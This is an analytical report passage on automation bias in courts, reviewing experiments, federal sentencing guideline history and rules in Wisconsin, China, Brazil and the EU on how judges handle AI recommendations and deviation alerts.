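An early recommendation can act as an anchor, so some researchers want people to commit to a judgment before they see the advice. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* tested this in two experiments with lay participants, who judged defendants from testimony. Some gave a verdict before seeing an AI's assessment, and others saw the assessment first. In both experiments, when the AI was wrong, participants who gave a verdict first came closer to what the testimony indicated.

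For these participants, the benefit of seeing correct advice first was less certain than the harm from bad advice. Correct advice seemed to make verdicts more accurate in the first experiment, but the difference wasn't statistically significant in the second, which had more participants, more trials and a finer scale.

This comparison is between verdicts reached without advice and verdicts influenced by wrong advice. A court that asked judges to decide first would also need to know whether they keep their view after seeing the advice. An experiment published in 2019 by Grgić-Hlača, Engel and Gummadi, also with lay people, suggests that most would. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, participants changed their predictions in only 7 per cent of cases after seeing the algorithm's advice.

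The 7 per cent figure is easy to misread because it includes cases in which the participant already agreed with the algorithm. If participants disagreed with it in 35 cases out of 100, 7 changes would mean they gave way in one disagreement out of five. The figure also mixes good changes with bad ones. People who hold on to a first opinion will resist both mistaken and sound advice.

Ben Green and Yiling Chen's experiments from the same year give some idea of how well lay people can tell good recommendations from bad ones. Participants who saw the algorithm's recommendations predicted more accurately than a control group that didn't, but significantly less accurately than the algorithm alone. If they had accepted the good recommendations and rejected the bad ones, they would have beaten the algorithm.

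Green and Chen also found that race affected how people used the advice, which reduced false alarms about both Black and white defendants. However, in their summary of the results in *If it didn't happen, why would I change my decision?*, Yacoby, Green and colleagues (2022) say participants were more willing to raise their risk estimates in line with the algorithm when the defendant was Black. Participants would therefore have been more likely to accept a score that was too high if the defendant was Black.

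Seeing similar cases can also shift people's sentences in one direction. The experiment in *Investigating the Influence of Legal Case Retrieval Systems on Users' Decision Process* (2023) gave participants, mostly law students, past cases with harsher or lighter sentences to refer to. Those who saw harsher cases gave significantly harsher sentences, but lighter cases had no significant effect. Maryland's judges instead leaned towards leniency in violent cases. They are better evidence of how courts behave, because the students had no training in sentencing and nobody would blame them for a mistake. But the students' task resembles what Chinese software does, and nobody appears to have repeated the experiment with Chinese judges.

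Not every experiment finds that it matters whether people see an algorithm's prediction before or after making their own. Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues asked 531 lay people, recruited online, to predict whether offenders sentenced in Pennsylvania would be arrested again. Some saw the algorithm's prediction at once, while others made their own prediction first and could then revise it. The researchers reported no sign that seeing the algorithm's prediction first anchored people's own predictions.

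*Beyond AI advice* (2026) reuses the data from the people who predicted first to test an arrangement in which nobody receives advice. A person and the algorithm judge each case separately. If they agree, their decision stands, and if they disagree, a second person decides. The algorithm was right in 67 per cent of these cases. If each person is right 62 per cent of the time, and people and the algorithm make unrelated mistakes, the first person and the algorithm are both right in about 42 cases out of 100 and disagree in about 46. The second person gets about 28 of those 46 right, which makes about 70 correct decisions, compared with 62 for a person alone and 67 for the algorithm alone.

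The gain depends on the first person and the algorithm reaching their answers independently. If the first person sees the algorithm's answer and copies it, they never disagree, the second person never gets a case, and accuracy stays at 67 per cent. In real courts, judges and tools also make some of the same mistakes because they read the same criminal records, so the gain is likely to be smaller than in this example. A court president who receives a deviation alert is also a second reader, but she knows from the start that the software disagrees with the judge.

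### Explanations that judges set aside

Judges might recognise a bad recommendation more easily if they could see why the tool made it. Yacoby and colleagues tested this with eight sitting state judges who averaged 16 years on the bench and whose courts already used the PSA. Each judge thought aloud over a video call while deciding whether to release invented defendants, modelled on real cases from Iowa. After a first decision, the judge saw a counterfactual explanation, which lists single changes to the defendant's record that would have produced a different recommendation. For example, the tool might have suggested lighter conditions if the defendant had missed one court date instead of two.

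The hypothetical changes were meant to show how sensitive the tool was. If one old missed hearing moves a man from a monthly phone call to electronic monitoring, a judge might reasonably trust the recommendation less, or ask why he missed the hearing. At first, the judges mistook the changes for new facts about the defendant, and some revised their decisions to match. Once they understood that the changes were hypothetical, they ignored them. The researchers gave the last four judges a live lesson on how to use the explanations. Nearly all could then describe the explanations correctly, but these judges ignored them too.

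Yacoby and colleagues suspect that legal training is the reason. Lawyers often ask what would have happened if a defendant had acted differently, but not what would have happened if he had had a different past. Only one judge said that a large jump in the recommendation would make them question the tool.

Commenting on the ordinary reports, one judge said that a very high or very low score settled the matter, and that only scores of 3, 4 or 5 prompted a closer look at the individual risk factors. This judge would probably miss an error that pushed a defendant to 1 or 6. Another said that when the tool's view was close to their own, they tended to follow the tool for the sake of consistency, so small errors would go uncorrected. A third had been asked to follow the recommendations because officials wanted to evaluate them.

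Judges also saw errors that weren't there. One objected when a young defendant with no record scored 2 out of 6 for new criminal activity, apparently thinking the score counted the defendant's charges. The score predicts future arrests, and the tool rates young people as riskier. So a judge may reject a recommendation because she has misunderstood it, and in the court's records this would look the same as catching a mistake.

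With eight judges and about four cases each, the study can't show how common any of these habits are. It also planted no wrong recommendations. But the judges misread the explanations even though they already knew the tool, which should worry a court that plans to add explanations to its alerts and rely on judges to check them. An experiment on parole decisions, *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026), reports more encouraging results for explanations concerned with fairness, but it measures automation bias only as an agreement rate.

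### How often the advice appears

Most research treats a judge's willingness to follow advice as a fixed trait. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* proposes that it changes with what the judge has seen so far. In the simplest version,

*r* = *b* + *a* × *e*

where *r* is the chance that she follows a recommendation she would otherwise have rejected, *b* is her starting willingness, *e* is the share of her past cases that came with advice, and *a* is how strongly that exposure affects her.

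With invented values of 0.2 for *b* and 0.4 for *a*, a judge who gets advice in half her cases follows 40 per cent of the recommendations she disagrees with. If she gets it in every case, she follows 60 per cent. The formula does not take into account whether a recommendation is right. If 10 recommendations are wrong and she would have decided all 10 cases correctly alone, she makes 4 mistakes when she gets advice in half her cases and 6 when she gets it in every case.

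The same work models two effects in the opposite direction. A judge may stop responding if the tool labels too many people high risk, and she may lose trust in it as she sees it make mistakes. Similarly, even a few bad predictions can make doctors tire of alerts about sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection.

In bail cases, a judge learns of the tool's mistakes only when the defendant is released. She may therefore come to distrust its lenient recommendations while her trust in the harsh ones goes untested. Judges see even less evidence of mistakes in recommended prison sentences.

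All three effects are assumptions drawn from psychology, and the researchers haven't observed any judge becoming more compliant with exposure. The long-term evidence from Virginia and Kentucky, where judges seem to have used their tools less over time, suggests fatigue or indifference. A court with alerts could easily test both possibilities by varying how often the alerts appear.

### Judges and language models

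A language model can give a judge a complete draft with reasons, which may be harder to resist than a numerical risk score. No published experiment appears to have given professional judges AI-drafted rulings or suggested sentences with deliberate mistakes, though recent studies come close in different ways.

The largest experiment, reported in *Courts of Tomorrow* (Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash, 2026), randomly divided 1,559 trial judges in Pakistan, about half the country's total, into three groups. One group received JudgeGPT, an assistant built on Pakistani law, and training in how to use it. Another received the assistant and a general course on technology and law, and the third took only the general course. Training specific to the tool made judges use it four times as much. In a district with the median share of trained users, courts resolved an estimated 1,848 more cases a year, a rise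 of 6.3 per cent. Appeals fell slightly, and the judges' writing improved slightly on a measure that used a language model.

The fall in appeals is mildly reassuring about errors, since many bad rulings should have led to more appeals. But a party appeals only if someone notices a mistake and the party can afford to challenge it, and a plausible but wrong paragraph could satisfy the judge and both lawyers.

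The task judges give the assistant probably matters more. Mehmood and colleagues found that the specific training moved judges towards improving and summarising text and away from open-ended legal questions, whose answers are harder to verify. A judge who asks for help with her own paragraph can see if the model has changed its meaning, but one who asks what the law is may have nothing to compare the answer with. The training therefore moved judges towards tasks where they could check the output against something they already had, as the hotline workers could with the county's data system.

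Other recent studies compare models and judges working separately. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, an invented war crimes appeal that 31 American federal judges had already decided in an earlier experiment. The model followed precedent whether or not the defendant was portrayed sympathetically, while the judges were swayed by the portrayal. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026) compared several models with 123 retired judges on two fictional cases of rape and violence. The models' sentences varied less than the judges' and were closer to the judges' average, which served as a tentative stand-in for the unknown correct sentence.

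Closeness to the judges' average sentence is a weak test of a model's accuracy. If five judges give 4, 6, 8, 10 and 12 years, their average is 8 and they miss it by 2.4 years on average. A model that always suggests 7 misses by only 1, whatever the case deserves. Its mistakes would also be hard to notice, because its suggestions would nearly always look normal. The informative experiment would be to give judges a file in which the usual sentence is clearly wrong, attach a fluent draft that recommends it, and count how many object.

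American judges may not yet use these tools often enough to form habits. Northwestern University researchers surveyed federal judges in late 2025. More than 60 per cent of respondents had used generative AI in their work, according to LawNext's *Survey Finds Majority of Federal Judges Have Used AI in Their Work* (2026), but only 22.4 per cent used AI tools weekly or daily, according to Northwestern University's *Federal Judges Report Broad Adoption of AI Tools* (2026). Only 112 of the 502 judges contacted replied, and those interested in AI may have been more likely to do so.

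Some judges are developing their own precautions. In *When the Tool Shapes the Thinking*, Schlegel warns other judges that a model tends to produce arguments for whatever conclusion the prompt hints at, so a judge who consults it before reading the record may only strengthen her first impression. He suggests starting with issues where the judge already knows the answer, such as a straightforward motion to suppress evidence. This resembles the missing experiment on a small scale, since a judge who knows the answer will recognise a wrong one. But it covers only familiar questions, and judges in Maryland relied on the worksheet most when the offence was rare.

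## Rules on reasons, reporting and review

A judge who recognises that a recommendation is wrong still has to rule against it, and her court's rules can make that easier or harder. The court may require no explanation, or one addressed to the parties or to a superior. The explanation may go into the case file or her own record, and an appeal court or a court leader may be able to overturn the ruling. The longest record of how judges respond when such rules change comes from the US federal courts, where the recommendation is a range of months in prison that the judge works out from a written manual.

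### The federal sentencing guidelines

Before the sentencing guidelines took effect in 1987, federal judges could choose almost any sentence up to the legal maximum, and no statute required them to explain it. When researchers gave judges in one region identical case files, the sentences for the same bank robber ranged from 5 to 18 years, according to the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Report on the Continuing Impact of United States v. Booker* (2012). Congress created the Commission in 1984 to write guidelines that would reduce such differences.

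Under the guidelines, a judge uses the seriousness of the offence and the offender's criminal record to find a sentencing range, such as 51 to 63 months. Until 2005, judges had to sentence within the range unless the case had a circumstance that the Commission had not adequately considered. Lawyers call a sentence outside the range for that reason a departure, which is one kind of deviation.

The Commission started its baseline from data on nearly 100,000 past convictions, but it deliberately set many ranges for white-collar crime at or above past averages. If judges kept departing from the guideline for one type of offence, it planned to consider whether that guideline needed changing. Departures and public criticism both contributed to its decision in 2007 to lower the ranges for crack cocaine. A court that uses deviation flags could likewise treat a cluster of them as a sign of a possible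 fault in the baseline.

A defendant or a prosecutor can appeal a sentence. In 1996 the Supreme Court held in *Koon v. United States* that appeals courts should overturn a departure only if the trial judge had abused her discretion, because trial judges know the facts of each case better.

### The 2003 law and the Booker decision

By 2003 Congress thought judges were departing downwards too often, so it tightened the rules in the PROTECT Act, a law mainly about crimes against children. Judges now had to state a specific reason for each departure in the written judgment. Appeal courts had to decide afresh whether the departure was justified, and a judge whose departure they overturned could not depart again for a new reason. Congress also told the Commission to make downward departures substantially rarer, and the Commission banned some grounds for them and narrowed others. Judges, prosecutors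 and the Commission had to report more about sentencing, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The PROTECT (Amber Alert) Act and the Sentencing Guidelines* (2005).

The stricter appeals had defenders, including Goldstein (2004), whose *What Feeney Got Right* is named after the congressman who proposed the changes. The reporting was harder to defend. William Rehnquist, then Chief Justice, accepted that Congress could decide to reduce departures. But in the U.S. Supreme Court's *2003 Year-End Report on the Federal Judiciary* (2004), he wrote that collecting the figures judge by judge could look like an "unwarranted and ill-considered effort to intimidate individual judges", and that the Justice Department could already appeal against any departure it thought wrong. Dickran Tevrizian, a federal judge in California, ruled that reporting a judge's departures to Congress violated the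 separation of powers, according to Punch and Jurists' *U.S. v. Mendoza* (2003).

Rehnquist's objection depends on the difference between an appeal, in which a court examines one sentence and the defendant takes part, and a file of departures, which is a means of examining the judge, who may never learn how anyone used it. He thought such a file might frighten American federal judges even though they hold office for life. Chinese judges whose alerts count towards their appraisals have much more to lose.

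In January 2005 the Supreme Court changed the system again, in *United States v. Booker*. The guidelines had required judges to apply a higher range when they found certain facts, such as a larger quantity of drugs, even if no jury had found them. The court held that this violated the right to a jury trial. It struck out the provision that made the range binding, so the guidelines became advisory. It also struck out the provision that required appeal courts to decide afresh, and told them to ask whether a sentence was reasonable. Judges still had to calculate the range and give written reasons for leaving it. In 2007 the court confirmed in *Gall v. United States* that appeal courts should defer to the trial judge.

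### How often judges left the range

The U.S. Sentencing Commission separates reductions that judges made on their own initiative from reductions that prosecutors requested, often to reward a defendant for helping with an investigation. The table gives both as a percentage of all federal sentences, and the last column adds them together. The 2025 figures come from counts in the Commission's *Sentence Imposed Relative to the Guideline Range*.

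| Period | Rules in force | Below range on the judge's initiative | Below range at prosecutors' request | All below range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 1996 to April 2003 | Binding range, deferential appeals | 15.4 | 19.8 | 35.2 |
| May 2003 to June 2004 | Binding range, fresh review, more reporting | 5.7 | 23.4 | 29.1 |
| January 2005 to December 2007 | Advisory range, review for reasonableness | 12.6 | 26.1 | 38.7 |
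| December 2007 to September 2011 | Advisory range, deferential appeals | 17.4 | 26.8 | 44.2 |
| Fiscal year 2025 | Advisory range, deferential appeals | 18.6 | 25.2 | 43.8 |

Part of the drop from 15.4 to 5.7 per cent after the 2003 law comes from a change in record-keeping. Just before the law passed, the Commission began crediting prosecutors with some reductions that it had previously credited to judges. The last column, which counts every reduction regardless of who is credited, fell by 6.1 points. If prosecutors were actually asking for reductions at least as often as before, judges' own reductions fell by between 6 and 10 points.

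The rise after Booker is larger and doesn't depend on that change in the records. Judges went below the range on their own initiative in 5.7 per cent of cases under the 2003 law and in 17.4 per cent after 2007. The rate rose much more in some districts, such as the Middle District of Pennsylvania, where it went from 1.8 to 20.3 per cent in drug cases.

The rules affected how often judges deviated far more than how much. In all four periods up to 2011, the average reduction on a judge's initiative was about 40 per cent of the minimum, so a judge who rejected a 50-month minimum would typically give about 30 months. The federal rules gave judges little incentive to choose a smaller deviation, because they had to give a reason even for a sentence one month below the range. When a system flags only deviations beyond a fixed threshold, by contrast, a judge can clear the flag with a small change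 to the sentence.

Congress introduced the 2003 rules together, so their introduction doesn't show which of them reduced deviations. Booker is more informative because it removed only some of them. It ended the binding range and the fresh review, but judges still had to write down their reasons, and courts still had to send those reasons to the Commission within 30 days of the judgment. Judges' own reductions then tripled. A duty to write reasons, even for a central agency that counts them, therefore doesn't seem enough to keep many judges within a range. The comparison is only suggestive, because other things also changed, including a series of Supreme Court rulings that encouraged judges to consider each offender's circumstances.

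Deviating has also become less formal. Since Booker, judges have mostly used variances, which rest on the general sentencing purposes Congress lists in the statute. Judges had to give the parties advance notice of a departure, but they don't have to for a variance, according to the National Law Review (2025). The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *2025 Amendments in Brief* (2025) explains that in November 2025 the Commission removed from its manual the separate step for departures. These looser rules make it easier for judges to use their own judgment, but they can hurt a defendant who is sentenced above the range. In 2025 judges went above it in 4.8 per cent of cases, nearly always by variance, and some of those defendants may have had no chance to prepare an answer.

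Even so, 51.5 per cent of federal sentences fell within the range in 2025, twenty years after judges stopped having to obey it. This rate depends heavily on the mix of cases. Immigration offences made up 38 per cent of the total, and judges sentenced 70 per cent of those within the range. For all other crimes the rate was about 40 per cent, and for drug trafficking it was only 29 per cent. Software that flagged every federal sentence outside the range would flag nearly half of them, including many that prosecutors had asked for.

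### Differences between judges and between races

A defendant's sentence depended more on the judge when judges had more freedom to leave the range. Crystal Yang (2014), in *Have Interjudge Sentencing Disparities Increased in an Advisory Guidelines Regime*, linked almost 400,000 defendants to their judges and found that differences between judges had doubled since Booker. The U.S. Sentencing Commission found a similar pattern within two-thirds of districts, where differences in how often judges went below the range were smallest under the 2003 law and largest after 2007.

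Yang also found that judges appointed after Booker kept less closely to the guidelines than colleagues who had worked under the binding ones. Booker helps test the disagreement between Albright and Fan because it reduced the consequences of deviating but left judges with the same information. The overall rate of deviation rose within a few years, which fits Albright's view that judges respond to consequences. But if consequences were all that mattered, experienced judges should have moved as far as new ones. Some of them seem to have kept the habit of following the guidelines, as Fan would expect. New judges may also have differed in other ways, such as their politics. Still, a court that switched off its alerts shouldn't assume that judges who had worked under them would immediately go back to deciding as they did before.

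Yang concludes that prosecutors' charging decisions are probably a major source of disparity. Prosecutors seemed to decide whether to bring charges with a mandatory minimum, which judges normally cannot go below, based on which judge had the case. A rule that controls only judges can therefore shift decisions to others, such as prosecutors.

Researchers disagree about racial gaps in sentencing. The Commission found that Black men received longer sentences than white men in similar circumstances, and that the gap was widest after 2007. It warned that this did not prove bias, because its analysis left out things judges consider, such as violence in an offender's past. Yang (2012), in the working paper *Free at Last*, found that racial gaps appeared after periods when appeal courts deferred more, and inferred that judges respond to the chance of reversal. In the published version, Yang (2015)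 estimated the gap after Booker at two months, or 4 per cent of the average sentence. The gap was larger among judges appointed after the decision.

Sonja Starr and Marit Rehavi followed cases from arrest to sentence and compared them around the date of Booker, so that longer-running trends would not distort the result. They found no evidence that racial disparity had grown, let alone because of the decision. Such a comparison can miss gradual changes like those the Commission describes, but Starr and Rehavi also disagree with the Commission about whether disparity rose over the long term.

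Fischman and Schanzenbach, in *Racial Disparities Under the Federal Sentencing Guidelines*, conclude that judges' discretion probably reduces racial disparity and that mandatory minimums have a large effect on it. They criticise the Commission for comparing only defendants whose judges had made the same choice about departing. Suppose 100 Black and 100 white defendants have committed the same crime, for which the range starts at 50 months. Judges reduce the sentence to 30 months for 20 of the Black defendants and 40 of the white ones, and give the rest 50. The Black defendants then average 46 months and the white ones 42. A researcher who compares the defendants whose judges departed, and separately those whose judges didn't, would find no gap in either group and miss the four-month difference. The method could also hide a benefit of discretion, if judges were reducing sentences more often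 for Black defendants whose ranges were too harsh.

The federal evidence shows fairly clearly that looser rules let judges differ more from each other, but it is unclear whether this harmed Black defendants. The evidence also can't show whether the extra deviations were mistakes.

### Rules written for algorithms

The best-known American ruling on risk scores is *State v. Loomis*, which Wisconsin's Supreme Court decided in 2016. A judge who mentioned Eric Loomis's high COMPAS scores had sentenced him to six years in prison. Loomis objected that he couldn't challenge the scores because the company behind COMPAS kept the calculation secret. The court upheld his sentence but ruled that a judge may not use a score to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and must explain which other factors independently support the sentence.

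The court also required any report that includes a COMPAS score to carry written warnings to the judge that the company doesn't disclose how it calculates scores, that nobody had yet validated the tool on Wisconsin's population, that some researchers had questioned whether it rates minority offenders' risk too high, and that the tool needs regular monitoring and updating.

The warnings are the weaker half of the ruling. They are the same for every defendant, so they can't help a judge tell which score is wrong. They also don't give her separate information to check a score against, which the hotline workers in Allegheny County had. Christoph Engel and Nina Grgić-Hlača tested the Wisconsin warnings in 2021 on lay people with jury experience. The warnings changed people's estimates of risk but not their bail decisions, and people got no better at identifying who would reoffend.

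Wisconsin's duty to explain reverses the usual burden. Federal judges have to justify leaving the range, and the Chinese judges in Luo's study have to justify rejecting the software, but a Wisconsin judge has to justify a sentence in which she has used the score. She therefore cannot avoid writing reasons by agreeing with the tool, although she can probably find a few supporting factors in almost any file.

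China's main rules are the Supreme People's Court's opinions of December 2022, which the University of Oxford's *China* describes in detail. Under them, AI may never replace the judge's decision, however advanced the technology becomes, and the person who decides bears all the responsibility. Users may opt out of AI services. The opinions also encourage courts to use software that warns of deviations, but they don't explain how to reconcile this monitoring with the judge's freedom to decide. Opting out does little to protect that freedom if the judge's court president still receives the alerts.

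The opinions are guidance that nobody can enforce directly. Under them, courts should let the relevant authorities examine the logic of their systems. The opinions don't specify whether a court must tell the parties that it has used AI, and they don't entitle litigants to learn how AI contributed to a ruling. In 2025 the Xiamen Maritime Court, by contrast, required a party's lawyers to disclose which AI tools they had used, for what purpose and in which passages.

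Brazil's National Council of Justice, which oversees the country's courts, adopted a resolution on AI in March 2025. It bans systems whose results a human can't review, and systems that predict reoffending from people's traits or behaviour to provide grounds for a ruling. Under that rule, a Brazilian judge could not base a sentence on the kind of score that Wisconsin allows with warnings. If a judge uses generative AI to help draft a ruling, the court's internal system must record it. The judge chooses whether to mention it in the ruling, so auditors can find AI use that the defendant can't see from the ruling.

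The European Union's AI Act treats software that helps courts interpret facts and law, or apply the law to a case, as high-risk. Suppliers must design such systems so that the person overseeing them can understand their limits, stay aware of automation bias, and disregard or override the output. It is unusual for a statute to name automation bias, but awareness is a modest remedy, and the Act doesn't specify when courts should show a recommendation or who should be told about an override. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed these duties for court software until 2 December 2027.

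A deviation flag might fall outside these duties, because the Act exempts some systems that only detect deviations from earlier patterns of decision-making, as long as they aren't meant to replace or influence a completed human assessment without proper human review. The exemption probably covers software that checks finished judgments for a statistical report, but probably not software that flags a draft in order to change it. It doesn't cover any system that profiles individuals. The distinction is sensible in principle, but a judge who knows that someone will check her finished judgments may change her drafts to avoid being flagged, and the software would still count as a tool that doesn't influence her.

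The table compares four sets of rules that require judges to explain themselves.

| | Who must explain | Who reads the explanation | Can the record affect the judge? | Does the defendant see it? | Who can reverse the ruling? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal courts, 2003 to 2004 | A judge who leaves the range | The parties, appeal courts and the Commission | Perhaps, since officials collected figures on each judge | Yes | An appeal court, deciding afresh |
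| Federal courts since 2005 | A judge who leaves the range | The parties, appeal courts and the Commission | Hardly, since she holds office for life | Yes | An appeal court, if the sentence is unreasonable |
| Wisconsin since *Loomis* | A judge who uses the score | The parties and appeal courts | Only if voters notice | Yes | An appeal court |
| Chinese courts in Luo's study | A judge who rejects the software's advice | Court leaders | Yes, through appraisal | The 2022 opinions don't require it | Leaders can refer the case to a committee, and a higher court can hear an appeal |

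### When a duty to give reasons protects judgment

Many lawyers see written reasons as the main safeguard against rubber-stamping. Northon Salomão De Oliveira, a Brazilian lawyer, makes a strong version of this argument in a paper whose abstract appears in the Legal Theory Blog's *De Oliveira on the AI Judge and the Future of Judicial Power* (2026). He argues that a court's authority to bind people depends on a justification specific to their case, which a human judge has written and can defend, and which others can review. In his view, a statistical system can't supply this, however accurate it is, because its output is a correlation. He would allow software to support a judge as long as her own reasoning remains the legal act, and would treat anything beyond that as unlawful.

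His test is demanding. In Shenzhen, a language model drafts the reasons after the judge has decided, so she can defend them only if she has read them closely. A model can justify the opposite result just as fluently, so written reasons no longer show that anyone thought of them before deciding.

That was never certain, since some judges in both China and the United States seem to choose a result first and find reasons afterwards. A more dependable benefit of written reasons is that people affected by the ruling can challenge them.

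Suppose the judge in the invented theft case gives a first-time thief 4 months because he returned everything and apologised. The software flags the sentence because it falls outside the range of 6 to 18 months. If the rules require her to explain the deviation in the judgment, the prosecutor can reply that the thief returned the goods only after his arrest, the defendant can answer, and an appeal court can decide whether the timing matters.

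Suppose a judge plans to sentence a thief to 4 months, an AI system flags the sentence as a deviation, and she must explain it to the court president. He thinks 4 months will look odd in the statistics, so she raises the sentence to 6 months to avoid an argument. Her judgment gives reasons for 6 months and doesn't mention the flag. The thief serves 2 more months because of an objection that he never heard, that his lawyer couldn't answer, and that nobody can appeal against.

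De Oliveira's argument supports only the first of these duties. A private explanation to a superior gives the losing party nothing to contest, so it doesn't add to the court's authority in his sense. It mainly creates extra work for the judge and may damage her standing.

The evidence is consistent with this distinction but doesn't prove it. Federal judges give their reasons to the parties, and under deferential review they go below the range on their own initiative in almost a fifth of cases. The judges Luo studied give their reasons to leaders, and Luo describes them as starting from the recommended outcome. But the two groups also differ in tenure, workload and political system. Kentucky's judges, who usually had to say only a few words to a pretrial officer, went back to their old practice within a few years.

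Requiring public reasons also doesn't guarantee that judges will feel free to deviate. The 2003 law required them, and deviations still fell sharply, because judges knew that an appeal court would decide the question again and that officials were counting deviations. So the reader's power over the judge and the ruling seems to matter more than whether the explanation is public. A judge who gives public reasons is fairly free if the court reviewing them is deferential, but may not be if it is hostile.

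Private notices are also useful, because a judge who has made a slip would much rather learn of it privately than from an appeal.

Most of these rules also ask only judges who deviate to explain themselves, so a hurried judge saves time by agreeing. A court could remove that advantage by asking for two sentences of reasons in every case, written before or after the judge sees the advice. Wisconsin comes closest to this, though only for judges who use the score. Judges might paste the same two sentences into every file, so a court that tried this should check for that.

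### Designs and the evidence for them

The last table sorts the main features by strength of evidence. "Supported" means rulings in real courts changed in the expected direction when the rule changed. "Suggested" means the evidence is indirect or comes from other settings. "Untested" means nobody seems to have measured the feature's separate effect on judges.

| Feature | Probable effect | Evidence |
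|---|---|---|
| Binding range with fresh review on appeal | Fewer deviations, whether good or bad | Supported as a package by federal rates before and after 2005 |
| Recommendation that makes the favoured ruling safer for the judge | More agreement, though it may fade | Supported by Kentucky's bail decisions |
| Public reasons with deferential appeals | Judges can still deviate often, and parties can respond | Suggested by federal rates since 2005 |
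| Private justification to a superior | Fewer deviations, whether good or bad | Suggested by Luo's fieldwork, which gives no rates |
| Judge commits to a ruling before seeing the advice | Less influence from wrong advice, and perhaps from right advice | Suggested by experiments with lay people, which conflict |
| Judge has separate information to check the advice against | More wrong advice caught | Suggested by the child-protection hotline |
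| General warnings about the tool | Little change in decisions | Suggested by an experiment with lay people |
| Clusters of deviations prompt a review of the baseline | Fewer flags on rulings that were right | Suggested by the crack cocaine guidelines |
| Alert that only the judge sees | Slips corrected at little cost to independence | Untested |
| Figures on each judge's deviations | Pressure to conform | Untested apart from the rest of the 2003 law |
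| Same short reasons for agreeing and deviating | No saving of effort from agreeing | Untested |
| Defendant learns of the recommendation and any flag | Errors in the inputs become easier to challenge | Untested |

Both supported features change how often judges agree with a recommendation, but neither helps judges tell good recommendations from bad ones. The features that might help with this have mostly been tested outside courts or not at all.

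South Korea could test these features in its courts. Its Supreme Court adopted a staged plan for judicial AI in December 2025, which includes improving the sentencing system and assessing the risk of reoffending, according to Sungsoo Choi and Taeyeon Oh (2026). They reviewed Korean research on predicting judgments and found that no study had authors from both law and engineering, and that none of the legal work evaluated a Korean model. They want courts to treat judicial independence and the duty to give reasons as design requirements, and to start with simple models that a lawyer can follow before putting anything into use.

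Choi and Oh also point out that predicting guilt, the applicable law and the sentence are three separate tasks, and that choosing among them is a legal decision. The choice would affect flags too, because a judge can check an alert about an overlooked provision against the statute book, but not an alert about an unusually long sentence. Korea's courts could introduce alerts about overlooked provisions widely and limit alerts about sentence length to an experiment in which some judges only see the alert, some must also respond to it in the published judgment, and some never see it.
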